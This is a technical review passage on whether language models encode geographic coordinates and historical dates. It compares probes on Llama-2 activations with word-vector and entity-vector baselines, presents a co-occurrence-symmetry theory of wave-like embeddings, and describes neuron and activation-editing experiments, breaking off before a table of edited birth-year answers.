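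Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of Word2Vec and similar embeddings. The method counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses each word's counts to 300 numbers. Two cities get similar numbers if the paragraphs that mention them use similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. They computed the similarity of every pair of cities, then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.

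Louwerse and Zwaan used the cities' coordinates only to check the result, so the arrangement of the cities cannot have come from labels, as it can with a probe. The first axis of the map correlated with longitude at 0.61 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.29 for the *New York Times* and 0.32 for the *Los Angeles Times*. The second correlated with latitude at 0.32, 0.40 and 0.44, respectively. These maps are rough. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet of paper, the average positions they marked correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude.

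Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar only because both appear next to "Tennessee". To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other in a corpus of a trillion words. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, about as good as before, though the corpus was some 250,000 times larger.

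Later work found the same kind of signal in fiction. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that traditional text-based models could reproduce a map only if the city names themselves occurred together, while a model that stores individual instances did not depend on how often they occurred together. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) concludes from word embeddings that people could form geographical maps by general associative learning, without any dedicated spatial memory.

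### Fitting word vectors to coordinates

A second group of studies used labels, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained a logistic regression to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities, using Word2Vec vectors learned from 100 billion words of news. They used 60% of each set for training and 20% for testing. Among the numeric facts about countries, the regression predicted latitude and longitude best. The typical prediction was off by 7% of the ranking, compared with 30% for always guessing the average.

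They also found that the distances between the test cities' predicted positions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances. The similarity of the raw vectors gave only 0.45, so the regression had picked out the location information in the vectors. For countries, the correlations were 0.49 for predicted positions and 0.36 for raw vectors.

The regression's errors suggest that it placed each country near others that people describe in similar words. It put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, close to the Seychelles and Mauritius, and moved Central American countries towards South America. It predicted international calling codes well, because these follow geography (those starting with 2 are mostly in Africa), but it did worse than guessing the average on the numeric ISO code, which follows alphabetical order and has no effect on how people write about a country.

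Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a linear map from each set of word vectors to the real positions of cities and used the map's error to evaluate the vectors.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared Word2Vec with language models from 2021 on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The table gives the average error in kilometres for a linear probe and a small neural network.

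| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT-Large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| BERT-Base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| Shuffled coordinates, any input | 6,870–7,070 | 7,825–8,057 |

Word2Vec did best with the neural network. With the linear probe, it came second to BERT-Large, whose error was 11% smaller. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard concluded from these results that the language models had little advantage. The amount of training text may explain part of this, since Word2Vec learned from at least 100 billion words and BERT from about 3.3 billion.

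Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They also suggest that Liétard and his co-authors found little geographic information because their largest model had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2.

The first point is fair to Louwerse and Zwaan, who used 50 cities. It is less fair to Gupta and colleagues, whose test set contained only about 330 cities but whose correlation of 0.88 is not weak. The second point may explain why early language models did poorly, but it does not show how well word embeddings would do on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data, because they did not test this. Ruder's newsletter article *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* makes a similar criticism. He found the map unsurprising given the earlier work, and argued that researchers need to compare recent models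 with older ones to know whether the recent ones are any better at geography.

### Word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's names

Barenholtz made this comparison for the world places and the historical figures. He fitted the same ridge probes to averaged word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, three published sets with 300 numbers per word. He left out names that contained no known words.

| Input to the probe | R², world places | R², year of death | Names covered, places / figures |
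|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 85% / 98% |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 | 88% / 97% |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 | 92% / 98% |
| Llama-2-7B, as published | 0.88 | 0.79 | all |

A probe can therefore recover half or more of the variance in coordinates without a network that processes the name. But its predictions are still inaccurate. With fastText, the root-mean-square error for places is 64% of the error from always guessing the average location, compared with 35% for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2's R² barely fell when Barenholtz reduced its activations to 300 numbers, so its advantage does not come from having longer activations.

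The form of the names may account for some of the word vectors' score. Averaged word vectors do about as well as *How High Is 0.6?* estimated for spelling alone, and both methods use only the parts of a name. Names containing "von" or "ibn", for example, give information about place however a researcher encodes them.

To see which associations a probe could use, Barenholtz took 15,923 frequent words, leaving out country names and other geographic terms. He measured how similar each word's GloVe vector was to the vectors of 33,500 place names, and correlated this similarity with latitude and longitude. Words with British spellings, such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", were more similar to the names of eastern places. The words most typical of western places included "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities, and "anaheim", a city in California. "Mozambican" and "dengue"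 were more similar to the names of southern places. The words associated with northern places were a mixture that included "theorem" and "xerox", and Barenholtz does not try to interpret them.

The strongest correlations were about 0.45, so a single word could explain up to a fifth of the variance in a coordinate. None of these words gives a position. British spelling, for example, mostly separates Britain and the countries that share its conventions from the United States, so it can help a probe tell which side of the Atlantic a place is on but can't help it distinguish two towns in Kent. Barenholtz chose the words for their extreme correlations, so the list illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

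In a second experiment, Barenholtz removed the directions spanned by country names from the GloVe vectors and refitted the probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47, whereas removing matched random words lowered it by 0.032. Removing words for climate and weather lowered it by only 0.019. Most of the signal remained after each removal, so the probe does not depend on one kind of word.

### Vectors for identified places and people

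An average of word vectors is the same for places or people that share a name. The word "Hamilton" has one vector, whether it refers to the city in Ontario, the city in New Zealand or the American statesman. Barenholtz therefore also used static entity vectors, which give each of the two cities its own 300 numbers. These vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, which was trained on the English Wikipedia of April 2018 using the links between articles as well as the words around those links.

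The table compares the inputs on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
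| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Wikipedia2Vec's word and entity vectors come from the same text and training, so the entity vectors' gain over the word vectors comes mostly from having a separate vector for each place or person. This gain closes most of the gap between the word vectors and the language models. For year of death, the entity vectors are level with Llama-2-7B, with a difference in R² of about 0.01 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05). For places, they fall about 0.11 short of Llama-2 but match Pythia.

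However, the entity vectors match Pythia only on R². Their median error for places is 2,448 km, more than twice Pythia's 1,192 km. R² penalizes large misses heavily, so Pythia must place most names fairly closely and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about most places. Barenholtz describes their map as a blurred version of Llama-2's. Similarly, the entity vectors' median error on year of death is 30% larger than Llama-2's, even though the R² values are nearly equal.

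Word associations can explain why a probe puts places in roughly the right region and people in roughly the right era, but they are a weaker explanation for why half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 km of the true location.

### Subtracting what word vectors predict

Barenholtz also tested whether the language models and the word vectors hold the same information about places and dates. He fitted a linear map $B$ from the table of static word vectors $S$ to the table of activations $A$, which splits the activations into two parts:

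$$A = SB + (A - SB)$$

The first part is what the word vectors can predict, and the second is the remainder. The fit uses no coordinates or dates. New probes were then trained on the remainder.

| Model | R² for places, before | After | R² for year of death, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20–0.29 | 0.70 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.78 | 0.29–0.33 |

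The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations but most of the probes' accuracy. Two controls rule out simple artefacts. Removing the same share of variance along random directions and repeating the subtraction with each word vector assigned to the wrong name both left R² almost unchanged.

This large drop would occur even in a model with a perfect map, as would the drop after removing country membership. GloVe predicts latitude with an R² of 0.47, so even if one entry of the activation were exactly the latitude, a new probe could reach an R² of at most about 0.53 after the subtraction.

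The size of the drop can mostly be predicted from scores in the earlier comparison. For an ordinary regression, the R² after such a subtraction equals the R² of both inputs together minus the R² of the word vectors alone. Barenholtz found that adding static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so the R² of both together is nearly the same as that of the activations alone. For Llama-2, this predicts 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 for latitude with GloVe and 0.88 − 0.57 = 0.31 for longitude with Word2Vec, with the other two combinations in between. The measured range was 0.27 to 0.39. For year of death, the same calculation gives 0.28 to 0.36, and the measured range was 0.29 to 0.33.

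The test confirms that the activations contain the word vectors' information about places and dates, but it cannot show whether the model stores this information as a set of associations or as a map. The word vectors and activations also both encode country and century, which is why Barenholtz removed this group membership in his other experiment.

The accuracy that remains after the subtraction also doesn't have to come from a map. It could come from the associations of the identified place, which are richer than those of the words in its name. Entity vectors' R² for coordinates is 0.13 to 0.18 higher than that of word vectors built from the same text.

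### Less documented places and people

A model that has memorized associations should do best on names that appear often in its training text. Louwerse and Zwaan found some evidence of this pattern in the newspapers they studied. For the *Wall Street Journal*, a combined correlation for both coordinates was 0.49 for the 40 cities with the fewest mentions and 0.66 for the five with the most. But the groups of frequent cities were very small, and for the *Los Angeles Times* the most frequent group did worse than the middle one.

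In Barenholtz's data, 89% of the places and 63% of the figures have an entity vector. Those without one are probably less well documented on average. He trained each probe on all the training names and scored it separately on test names with and without a vector.

| Input to the probe | Places, with | Places, without | Year of death, with | Year of death, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
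| fastText | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Every probe does worse on names without an entity vector. For Llama-2, part of the drop must come from something other than the model having read less about these places and people, because R² falls about as much for an average of word vectors, which does not depend on how much anyone has written about the person or place as a whole. The names may be less informative, for example, or the people may span a narrower range of dates. The table does not favor memorization over the alternative that the model has a real map, because a model with a real map would also place poorly documented towns less accurately.

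Scoring only names with an entity vector makes all the probes look better by a similar amount, so it has little effect on the comparison between inputs.

### Limits of the baseline

In some respects the comparison favors the entity vectors. They start from the correct identity of each place or person, which Llama-2 has to work out from the name. They are also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names, and on the links between its articles. An article about a town usually links to its county, its country and nearby places, so the links indicate roughly where the town is. Entity vectors therefore hold more than the word associations of ordinary text. Barenholtz calls them an existence proof. They show that fixed associations can support most of the probe's accuracy once the identity is known, but they don't show that Llama-2 works this way.

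In other respects the baseline is too weak. Averaged word vectors ignore word order and context, so they probably understate how well word associations can predict dates and locations. Differences in training text and architecture also confound the comparison, as they do the one between Llama-2 and Pythia.

Larger models might also beat the baseline by more. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² for year of death rose by 0.05 from Llama-2-7B, the largest model in Barenholtz's comparison, to Llama-2-70B. If the larger model gained as much on the people who have an entity vector, it would reach about 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the entity vectors. Barenholtz accepts that larger models may encode more than a coarse sorting by country and century. An earlier version of his paper included a separate analysis of 272 cities, which the current version omits.

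Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. He suggests testing names whose true location or date differs from what the surrounding words imply. One candidate is French Polynesia, which Gupta and colleagues' regression put in the wrong ocean. If a probe on Llama-2 placed it and similar territories in the Pacific, and probes on word and entity vectors did not, shared vocabulary would be a much less plausible explanation of the Llama-2 probe's success.

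## Why does learning from text make dates and coordinates linearly readable?

A probe can use word associations to infer that a town mentioned near "fjord" is probably Scandinavian, but these associations don't explain why the vectors would put 1850 between 1800 and 1900. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*, propose that this order arises because words for nearby times or places occur together more often than words for distant ones. If the frequency depends only on the distance, the learned vectors vary in smooth waves with time or position, and a linear probe can add up a few waves to get nearly a straight line. The researchers prove this for static word embeddings and support it with experiments on language models.

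### From word counts to eigenvectors

The theory starts from a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The entry for the two words is

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

The entry is 0 if the words occur independently, 1 if they occur together three times as often as they would by chance, and −2 if they never occur together. It is close to the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, a standard measure of word association, which is 1.10 when the ratio is three.

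Word2Vec learns by increasing the dot product of the vectors for words that occur together and decreasing it for randomly chosen pairs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its training objective with a simpler approximation. They proved that, with a suitable weighting of word pairs, training then makes the dot products as close as possible to the table:

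$$\min_W \; \|WW^{T} - M^{\star}\|^2$$

Here $W$ has one row per word and $d$ columns. With 25,000 words, the table $M^{\star}$ has 625 million entries, far more than a few hundred columns can reproduce. The best approximation uses the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $M^{\star}$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Word $i$'s coordinate $k$ is the $i$-th number in eigenvector $k$, multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$.

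The simplified models, trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, learned these directions one at a time, starting with those with the largest eigenvalues. The models' features and benchmark scores were close to Word2Vec's.

### Why the eigenvectors are waves

Suppose the entry for two years depends only on the interval between them, so that 1850 and 1860 have the same entry as 1950 and 1960. This property is translation symmetry, because moving both years by the same amount changes nothing. If $x_i$ is the position of word $i$ on the timeline, then

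$$M^{\star}_{ij} = C(|x_i - x_j|)$$

for some function $C$, known as the kernel. Real text follows this rule only approximately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found that the interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variance in their entries in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia.

To see why the symmetry leads to waves, multiply the table by a wave $e^{ikx}$, which combines a cosine and a sine. The result at position $x$ is a sum over the distances $a$ to all the other positions:

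$$\sum_a C(|a|)\,e^{ik(x+a)} = \Big(\sum_a C(|a|)\,e^{ika}\Big)\,e^{ikx}$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $x$, so the wave keeps its shape, which makes it an eigenvector. If the kernel is smooth, a fast wave has a small eigenvalue because its neighbouring peaks and troughs largely cancel, so the slow waves have the largest eigenvalues.

This argument is exact for a loop such as the months, where every position has the same neighbours. A timeline has ends, so the waves need some adjustment. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues use a kernel that decays exponentially, $C(\Delta x) = e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, on a timeline rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A large $\sigma$ means that co-occurrence falls slowly with distance. Up to a normalizing constant, component $n$ of the embedding at position $x$ is

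$$a_n \sin(k_n x) \;\; (n \text{ odd}), \qquad a_n\Big(\cos(k_n x) - \frac{\sin k_n}{k_n}\Big) \;\; (n \text{ even}), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

The subtracted term gives each cosine an average of zero. The frequencies $k_n$ rise with $n$ and satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$ for the sines and $\tan k = k/(1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2)$ for the cosines. The size $a_n$ falls as the frequency rises.

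Places work the same way in two dimensions, with waves across the map. Towns and states don't lie on a regular grid, so the components have no neat formula, but the leading ones still vary slowly from one side of the map to the other.

### Reading a straight line from a curve

In an illustrative calculation that is not from the paper, the years from 1700 to 2020 are spread evenly and rescaled so that 1860 is at 0 and one unit is 160 years. If the kernel decays very slowly, the first three components are proportional to $\sin(\pi x/2)$, $\cos(\pi x)$ and $\sin(3\pi x/2)$, and they account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance in the embeddings. Since $\cos(\pi x) = 1 - 2\sin^2(\pi x/2)$, plotting the first two components against each other gives a parabola.

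Although the code is curved, a linear probe can read it almost perfectly. Using the first component alone, the best rule predicts $x$ as $0.81\sin(\pi x/2)$. The covariance between $x$ and the sine is $4/\pi^2$, and their variances are 1/3 and 1/2, so

$$R^2 = \frac{(4/\pi^2)^2}{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

The cosine adds nothing, because it has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Adding $\sin(3\pi x/2)$ with a weight of −0.09 raises R² by $96/(81\pi^4) \approx 0.012$, to about 0.998.

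| True year | Predicted from one sine | Predicted from two sines |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1860 | 1860 |
| 1900 | 1910 | 1896 |
| 1940 | 1952 | 1942 |
| 1980 | 1980 | 1985 |
| 2020 | 1990 | 2004 |

The root-mean-square error is about 11 years with one sine and 4 years with two. The largest errors are at the ends of the range, where the first sine flattens out. A linear probe can therefore have a high R² even if the years don't lie on a straight line in the activations. Modell found that the function of release date easiest to predict from Llama-2-7B was almost exactly the year. This doesn't rule out a sinusoidal code, since the correlation between $\sin(\pi x/2)$ and $x$ is 0.993.

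The curve also causes errors in extrapolation. A probe on the first sine, trained only on years up to 1956, would date 2020 to 1981. Barenholtz's probe made the same kind of error on the last period when that period was missing from the training data, though its errors were much larger relative to the period's length.

How easily a probe can read the year depends on the kernel. If co-occurrence falls very quickly with distance, the first component approaches $\sin(\pi x)$, which is zero at both ends of the timeline. A linear probe that uses this component alone predicts the year with an R² of only 0.61.

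### Error and the number of components

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of the best linear probe that uses the first $r$ components. The error $\varepsilon^2$ is the squared error divided by the total squared size of the coordinates, which equals 1 − R² here. For evenly spaced positions, and in the limit of very many words, the bounds for a timeline and a map are

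$$\varepsilon^2 \le \frac{12}{\pi^2}\,\frac{1}{r-1} \;\; \text{(time)}, \qquad \varepsilon^2 \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{r}{\pi}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\Big)^{-1} \;\; \text{(places)}$$

With 100 components, the error is at most about 0.012 for time and 0.12 for places. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for time but about four times as many for places, because a map has many more slow waves, which run in different directions.

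These bounds are much looser than the worked example because the proof treats the positions as a loop. On a loop, the coordinate jumps from 1 back to −1, and it takes many smooth waves to approximate a jump well. The same kind of calculation gives an R² of 0.61 for two components and 0.89 for ten. A timeline with ends has no jump, so a few components approximate the coordinate much better. This fits Heinzerling and Inui's finding that two to six PLS components were nearly enough for Llama 2 13B, although PLS uses the labels and the theory does not.

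Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues tested the prediction on embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe without a ridge penalty to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others. The training error fell at the predicted rate as they added components, but the test error peaked when the number of components matched the number of training years. At that point, the regression has just enough weights to fit every training year exactly, including noise, but those weights may have to be very large. Large weights magnify small irregularities in the embeddings of the test years. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the peak.

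### Evidence from Wikipedia and language models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues built their embeddings from 2.72 billion tokens of the November 2023 English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted two words as occurring together if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. They calculated the eigenvectors directly, without training a network, so the experiment tests whether the text has the right symmetry. The claim that training arrives at these eigenvectors depends on the earlier paper.

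The exponential kernel fitted the co-occurrence of both months and years well. The components for the years followed the predicted waves, except for kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in very many articles. The predicted sizes of the components were less accurate in absolute terms. About half of the table's eigenvalues are negative, while the simpler version of the theory assumes none are.

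They also compared the predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model from 2024, at the end of prompts such as "In the year 1776". The years again formed a curve, but 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because Gemma's tokenizer splits years into digits. This similarity is unrelated to historical time.

For geography, they built a table in which the entry for two US states depends only on the distance between them, and compared its eigenvectors with the leading components of word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma. The patterns looked similar, but this evidence is qualitative because they chose the rate at which the entries decay with distance by eye. They also left out Gemma's first component, which mainly picked out states whose names have two tokens, such as West Virginia.

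Storan and colleagues extended the theory to the night sky, where positions can be treated as points on a sphere. If the entry for two stars depends only on the angle between them, the components are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The first three are the star's three-dimensional coordinates. They reanalysed activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. The three best-aligned dimensions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. For the next set of harmonics, the average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of the seven models they examined showed the harmonics in the predicted order.

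The same structure appeared more weakly in four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens, with a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Some agreement was to be expected, because the guides had been selected from 24 astronomy books for having word statistics that correlated with positions in the sky. In the Wikipedia sample, which was 130 times larger, that correlation was only 0.01. Whether text has the required symmetry therefore depends on the kind of text as well as the amount.

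If places were spread evenly over the globe, a linear probe on the first three harmonics of a spherical code could predict latitude with an R² of 0.99 but longitude with only 0.56, because longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. The difference should be smaller in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, because most of the places are on land and far from the jump, and higher harmonics would reduce it further. Llama-2-7B's scores for latitude and longitude were nearly equal.

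### Removing the co-occurrence of the months

The months form a circle even without direct information about how often they occur together, in phrases such as "from January to March". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to 0, as if any two months occurred together exactly as often as chance. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but that would push the entries towards −2. In a 1,000-dimensional embedding, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is ambiguous). The dot products between months also came close to the original entries, which the embedding had no direct access to.

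This depends on the limited number of dimensions. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would reproduce the zeros too. An embedding with only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words has to fit the patterns that many words share, and many words besides the months are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite.

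They describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that influences the text without appearing in it. Here it is the time of year $t$. Word $i$ has a season $t_i$ in which it is most common:

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

The function $g$ is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

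where $K$ depends only on the interval between the two words' seasons. The symmetry therefore holds for all seasonal words, including pairs such as "ski" and "December".

A rough calculation shows why setting the entries for pairs of months to zero barely changes the months' coordinates. Suppose there are 1,000 seasonal words, spread evenly over the year, and the entry for any two of them is 0.1 times the cosine of the angle between their seasons. The two leading eigenvectors are then once-a-year waves, each with an eigenvalue of 50. The 12 by 12 block for the months has eigenvalues of at most 0.6, so removing it has little effect on those eigenvectors. Each month's coordinates then depend on 988 words instead of 1,000 and shrink by about 1%.

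Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that ten strongly seasonal helper words were enough to recover the order of the months without any direct information about pairs of months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work as helpers. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of helper words.

A similar result was already known for analogies such as "king − man + woman ≈ queen", which still hold after deleting every sentence that contains both words of a pair such as king and queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which words have yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine. Many words share each attribute, so the leading eigenvectors hardly depend on any one pair.

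For places, the latent variable would be location, which affects the use of words such as "fjord" and "krone" as well as place names. This would explain why most of the location signal in GloVe remained after Barenholtz removed the directions for country names. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues ran this experiment only on months, but suggest that a similar argument applies to geography.

### Borders, names and context

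Two towns on either side of a border may occur together much less often than two equally distant towns in the same country. In the extreme case, the matrix entry for two places would have one value if they are in the same country and a lower value if they are not. The useful eigenvectors would then give every place in a country the same number, and if the countries were of equal size, they would not put the countries in any order. This is the code of separate country labels that could make a probe's results misleading. The same mathematics can therefore produce either a smooth map or a set of labels, depending on the text. We cannot tell from the comparison for US states which applies to the world map, because all the states are in one country.

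Text probably has both kinds of structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the theory to concepts arranged in a tree, where co-occurrence depends on the distance between branches. As an embedding gains dimensions, it captures progressively finer patterns. A tree of continents, countries and provinces would be a natural test case.

The theory also assumes that each word has its own row in the table, but a name such as "Dante Alighieri" would not be a single entry in a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Researchers can get around this in a static embedding by treating a phrase as one word, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues did for the 365 dates of the year. The theory does not describe how Llama-2 combines the pieces of a name, but it could still explain why the result has a certain shape if later training pushes the activation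 for a name towards the same word statistics.

These explanations also don't cover how context changes a word's representation. In a static embedding, the vector for "May" mixes the month with the verb. In Gemma, May was out of place on the circle of months when the prompt was only "May". When the prompt began "The month of the year is", May moved towards its proper position through the layers. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues leave this process to future work. Storan and colleagues note that their theorems concern word embeddings and that applying them to language models "rests on an empirical premise".

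Transformers also learn from more than pairs of words. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on child-directed speech, with separate tokens for spoken words and for things in the surroundings. Early in training, the models' gains in linking the two followed how often the tokens occurred together, but later gains diverged from these counts. If models learn dates and places in the same way, pairwise statistics may explain the rough map and timeline, while the finer detail depends on information that the theory leaves out.

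## Does the model use the dates and positions that a probe reads?

Word statistics can explain how a date gets into the activation for a name, and a probe can show that it is there, but neither shows whether later layers use it. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its output changes. The experiments so far give stronger evidence that models use dates than that they use places.

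### What an intervention adds

The most direct intervention moves an activation just far enough to change a probe's prediction by a chosen amount. If the probe predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest change that raises the prediction by $\Delta$ years is

$$x' = x + \Delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

Here $x'$ replaces $x$ as the input to the remaining layers. If the edit changes the model's answer, the later layers respond to that direction. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have found a date that those layers don't use, at least for that question.

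A failed edit can also mean that the direction was wrong. In the earlier toy table for ridge regression, the probe without a penalty had weights of 100 and 0, so raising its prediction by a century means adding (1, 0) to the activation. The probe with a penalty had weights of about 82 and 9, so the same change means adding (1.2, 0.13). The two probes make similar predictions but lead to different edits. When activations have thousands of entries, the edits can differ far more, since many sets of weights predict about equally well.

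A successful edit shows that changing the activations along the direction affects the later layers, but the model may normally get the date in another way. Researchers can test whether the model relies on that direction by removing the information it carries and checking whether the model can still give the date.

### Neurons aligned with the probes

Gurnee and Tegmark searched the MLPs for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their probe's weights. A neuron uses its input weights to compute a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and, depending on the result, adds a multiple of its output weights back to the stream. When Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto the weights of the most similar neurons, the results followed the true dates and positions for every type of entity in their data.

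One of these, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. This is fairly close to the probe's correlation of about 0.89 on the same dataset (R² of 0.79). Gurnee and Tegmark picked the neurons for their similarity to the probe, so the correlation does not confirm the probe independently. But the model learned the neuron's weights only from predicting text, without a list of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore treat the probes as a rough upper bound on what the model represents and single neurons as a lower bound.

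They then tested whether L19.3610 affects the output. They gave the model sentences of the form "[work] by [creator] was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They set the neuron to the same value on every token, varied that value, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. The prediction changed for all three works they tried: a famous song, a film and a book. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons in the layer, which they describe as random but which are the first nine. Three works are a very small sample. Also, a neuron that writes more strongly to the residual stream will tend to change predictions more, whatever it encodes.

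In another experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and recorded where the model's loss rose most. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The table summarizes the ten largest increases for each neuron.

| Neuron set to zero | Kind | Next tokens that became harder to predict | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 | space | seven climate codes, two digits of temperatures, one month | 2.11 |
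| L20.7423 | space | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", two digits of years, one word fragment | 1.97 |
| L18.9387 | time | nine parts of song or album titles, mostly from the early 1990s, one initial | 2.25 |
| L19.3610 | time | seven parts of titles, two digits of years, one part of a name | 1.08 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. These effects are large, but they are the most extreme cases from a large amount of text. Gurnee and Tegmark do not give the average rise in loss or the results of zeroing other neurons, so the lists illustrate what each neuron contributes but do not measure how much the model depends on it.

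The lists also fit narrower explanations than a map. All seven climate codes are Aw or Am, both tropical climates in the Köppen system. In six of the seven cases, the preceding text already describes the climate as tropical, as in "tropical savanna climate". A neuron that responds to tropical climates would produce the same list without any information about latitude. A neuron for Europe is closer to a yes-or-no region label than to a coordinate. Fixing the value of L19.3610 changes the predicted decade, but the neuron seems to matter most for completing titles.

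Neither experiment edited the probe's own direction. A neuron with output weights close to that direction also adds something outside it, which could have caused the changes in the model's output. The experiments therefore show that some neurons sensitive to dates and places affect predictions, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses the whole timeline or map that a probe recovers.

### Editing a birth year

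Heinzerling and Inui edited activations along the directions found by their PLS regressions. For each property, they tested the edits on 100 people or places left out of the regressions. They added a multiple $\alpha$ of one component's direction to the activation and asked the model for the property's value, as in "In what year was Karl Popper born? One word answer only." They repeated this for 80 values of $\alpha$, chosen to cover the range of the training data along that direction.

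Editing one layer at one token had too little effect, since later layers can undo a local change. Heinzerling and Inui therefore edited five neighbouring layers, centred about 30% of the way through the model, and up to four tokens around the end of the name. They chose this setting by searching for where edits to birth years worked best in Llama 2 7B, then used it for all properties and models.

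The unedited Llama 2 13B correctly gives Popper's birth year as 1902. The table shows its answers after edits along three of the PLS components, with $\alpha$ scaled to run from −1 to 1.

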